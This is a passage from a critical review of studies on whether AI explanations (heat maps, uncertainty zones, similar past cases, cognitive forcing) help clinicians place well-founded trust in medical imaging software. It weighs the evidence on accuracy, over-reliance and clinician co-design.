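Explanations did best when researchers asked clinicians whether they were useful, and worst when researchers tested what happened if the AI was wrong. Only six studies directly measured safety, the outcome closest to well-placed trust. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed, and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time in a test that included deliberately misclassified cases. In the mixed study, explanations made six clinicians more confident in the AI's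 wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The two positive studies and the one that found no effect all came from Federico Cabitza's research group in Milan.

The 23 positive results for decisions probably overstate how much explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues include the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, although nearly all the improvement came from the AI's prediction, not the heat map. They also call the 2.1-point gain from similar past cases significant, but the original paper reports that it was not (p = 0.53).

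Most of the studies were weak. The reviewers rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 moderate and 8 low. These ratings add up to 52, as do the counts of study designs, but the review covered 51 studies, so the reviewers may have counted one twice. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Still, a study of five radiologists can't show much about radiologists in general, even if it is run carefully.

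Only four of the studies took place in clinical care. None examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust the software. That is a serious gap, because a radiologist who has used a program for a year may have learned that it makes mistakes on portable X-rays, or may have stopped checking it.

### An earlier review of trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Of the seven that concerned medical images, four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

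At least two of those four studies surveyed attitudes instead of testing a system. In one, 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan were more inclined to trust and use AI if they thought its results were easier to understand. Another surveyed 86 British radiographers. Their answers may match how clinicians would respond to a real system, but they are predictions, like the answers in Ketabi and colleagues' survey.

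The later review found a higher share of positive results for trust (24 of 33, compared with 4 of 7 in the earlier one), but the earlier sample is too small for the difference to mean much. Neither figure shows whether the extra trust was deserved. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish how much trust was warranted.

In Gaube's X-ray experiment, one of the seven imaging studies, annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists diagnose more accurately but had little effect on their trust. A developer who had measured only trust would have concluded that the annotations didn't work.

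### Adding detail and showing uncertainty

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports the breast cancer experiment, in which clinicians judged the AI less well when they knew more about each result. The 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant in sets of ten. They did the first set without AI, and each later set came with more information than the one before.

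| Display | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Change in trust, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 73.6% accurate (starting point) | 3.03 (starting point) |
| Probability of each diagnosis added | +0.5 | −0.05 |
| Tumour's estimated location added | −7.3 | +0.06 |
| Location with low and high confidence added | −6.8 | −0.15 |

The clinicians did better with any version of the AI than without it. Both falls in accuracy were statistically significant, but none of the changes in trust were. On average, the clinicians gave their highest trust ratings to the display they were least accurate with. They also took longer to decide with the most detailed version than with the plain answer.

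Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The software may also have marked the wrong place on some images, which could be more misleading than marking nothing. Either way, a trust questionnaire would not have measured the seven-point drop in accuracy.

The probabilities in Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment made almost no difference, but another way of showing uncertainty has had a much larger effect. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on mammography research presented at a radiology conference. The software puts each mammogram in one of three zones. The AI's positive results are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative results are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

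With the zones, radiologists found 95% of the cancers, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared did not differ significantly. Hall does not say how many radiologists or mammograms the study included, and the article's summary gives 93% instead of 95%.

The researchers must have used a set of mammograms with a much higher share of cancers than in a real screening programme, where nearly all the women are healthy, because only 66.4% of the women whom the unaided radiologists cleared were free of cancer. Manisha Bahl, the breast radiologist who discussed the results, called for larger studies and validation in diverse screening populations.

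The zones show the radiologist when to set the AI aside, whereas she has to decide for herself how to use a probability. This may explain the difference between the two results. It also means that her trust can only be as well placed as the zones are. If the software put a cancer it had missed in the "rule-out" zone, that would encourage her to accept the mistake.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. Doctors have a similar problem with quick diagnoses, which hospitals sometimes interrupt with checklists or a compulsory pause. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing.

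The researchers tested the idea on 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these were also told its confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

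| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate explanations and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong.

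Forcing barely changed the overall result, which suggests that it made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The table implies that, for meals where the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. On those figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the difference, but it is a reason for caution about adding such designs to very accurate software.

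Participants who reported more trust in the AI followed its wrong ingredient choices more often, but did not follow its right ones significantly more often. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort gained more from the forcing designs.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that giving an answer first works better than waiting. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments.

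Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals, using either a black-box AI or a transparent one that displayed the basis for its output. The specialists had the AI either from the start or as a check on their finished work. When they used it as a check, they detected individual disturbances about 30% better with the transparent AI than with the black box. But checking took longer, and most of them preferred to have the AI from the start.

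### Showing both sides

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the AI's verdict was withheld. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for broken vertebrae on 18 particularly difficult X-rays. They recorded their own diagnosis, then saw one heat map supporting a fracture and another supporting no fracture, and decided again. Their accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, a very large gain if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Experienced readers improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), and less experienced readers benefited less.

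The participants always saw the heat maps on their second look, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the maps from that of thinking again. Ud Din and colleagues also report 10 participants, not 16. A heat map can look sensible even for an answer to which the network assigns almost no probability, as Selvaraju and colleagues showed with their cat and dog example. Showing two maps side by side could therefore make a poorly supported answer look as convincing as a well-supported one.

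An earlier experiment, reported in *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), replaced the software's verdict with similar past cases. Sixteen orthopaedists (ten specialists and six trainees) each diagnosed 18 spine X-rays. After each first answer, the software showed the doctor three earlier X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the answer and one with the opposite diagnosis.

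In this experiment, which produced the 2.1-point gain, the doctors changed their minds in only 16 of 288 decisions, 11 times for the better and 5 for the worse. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 6,000 decisions to establish an effect this small.

Six of the ten specialists improved at diagnosis and none of the trainees did, but the trainees rated the similar cases as significantly more useful than the specialists did. A company that tested the display only on trainees and asked only for ratings would have received enthusiastic ratings without learning that diagnosis had not improved.

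The cases could also mislead. For one patient with a fracture that is hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, the software retrieved similar X-rays of people without fractures.

Ud Din and colleagues count both experiments as positive results for safety. But neither display gave the doctors a verdict, so the experiments could not show doctors learning to reject a wrong one. Withholding the verdict prevents doctors from copying it, but they also lose the benefit of correct verdicts, which is large if the software is nearly always right.

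### Whether clinicians' involvement helps

Design with clinicians may well lead to better-placed trust, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Neither review reports an experiment comparing explanations designed with and without clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues recommend involving clinicians from the earliest stages, but the data they list collecting from each study do not include whether clinicians helped design the explanations. They therefore could not check whether studies in which clinicians helped had better results.

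Rosenbacke and colleagues describe research by Naiseh and others that comes fairly close to addressing this question, though it concerns cancer treatment, not imaging. The researchers interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about AI advice on prescribing. Some skipped explanations that slowed them down or seemed redundant, and some used explanations only to confirm what they already thought. The researchers then held co-design sessions with eight participants, which led to proposals such as showing alternative views and asking clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect.

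In a later experiment, the same team compared four types of explanation with no explanation in a group of 41 practitioners. The practitioners accepted the AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation, but they were no better at spotting wrong advice. The experiment didn't compare a co-designed display with an ordinary one, so it can't show whether the proposals from the sessions would have helped.

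Two clinicians also helped design the similar-case display that Cabitza's group tested in 2024. They thought it had great potential, partly because doctors already learn from similar cases in textbooks and at conferences. Their involvement may have made the display familiar and easy to use, but any effect on accuracy was too small for the experiment to detect.

Advocates of human-centred design make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that users will understand the explanations better. This is quite plausible, because clinicians can point out unfamiliar terms and confusing displays. Three studies of prostate MRI in Ud Din and colleagues' review offer some indirect support. Two of them tested heat maps and similar methods with ten radiologists each. In one, the radiologists found the maps hard to interpret, and in the other, the maps did not help them detect lesions more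 accurately. In the third study, seven radiologists reported better understanding with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. The studies differed in other ways, though, and explanations that use radiologists' vocabulary need not come from design sessions with radiologists. The case of the 27 ophthalmologists also suggests that researchers should test users' understanding as well as ask about it.

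Users will probably also trust the software more. Most studies in both reviews found that explanations raised trust, and participants in Fouad and colleagues' workshop expected the features they discussed to do the same. More trust would help clinicians who wrongly dismiss good software, but harm those who already accept too much.

The claim that users will make better decisions matters most to patients and has the least support. Cognitive forcing, the design with the clearest evidence of reducing over-reliance, came from psychological research on decision-making and was tested on laypeople, who didn't much like it. A design team that chose displays by user ratings would probably have dropped it, even though counting how often users caught the AI's mistakes would have given the team a reason to keep it.
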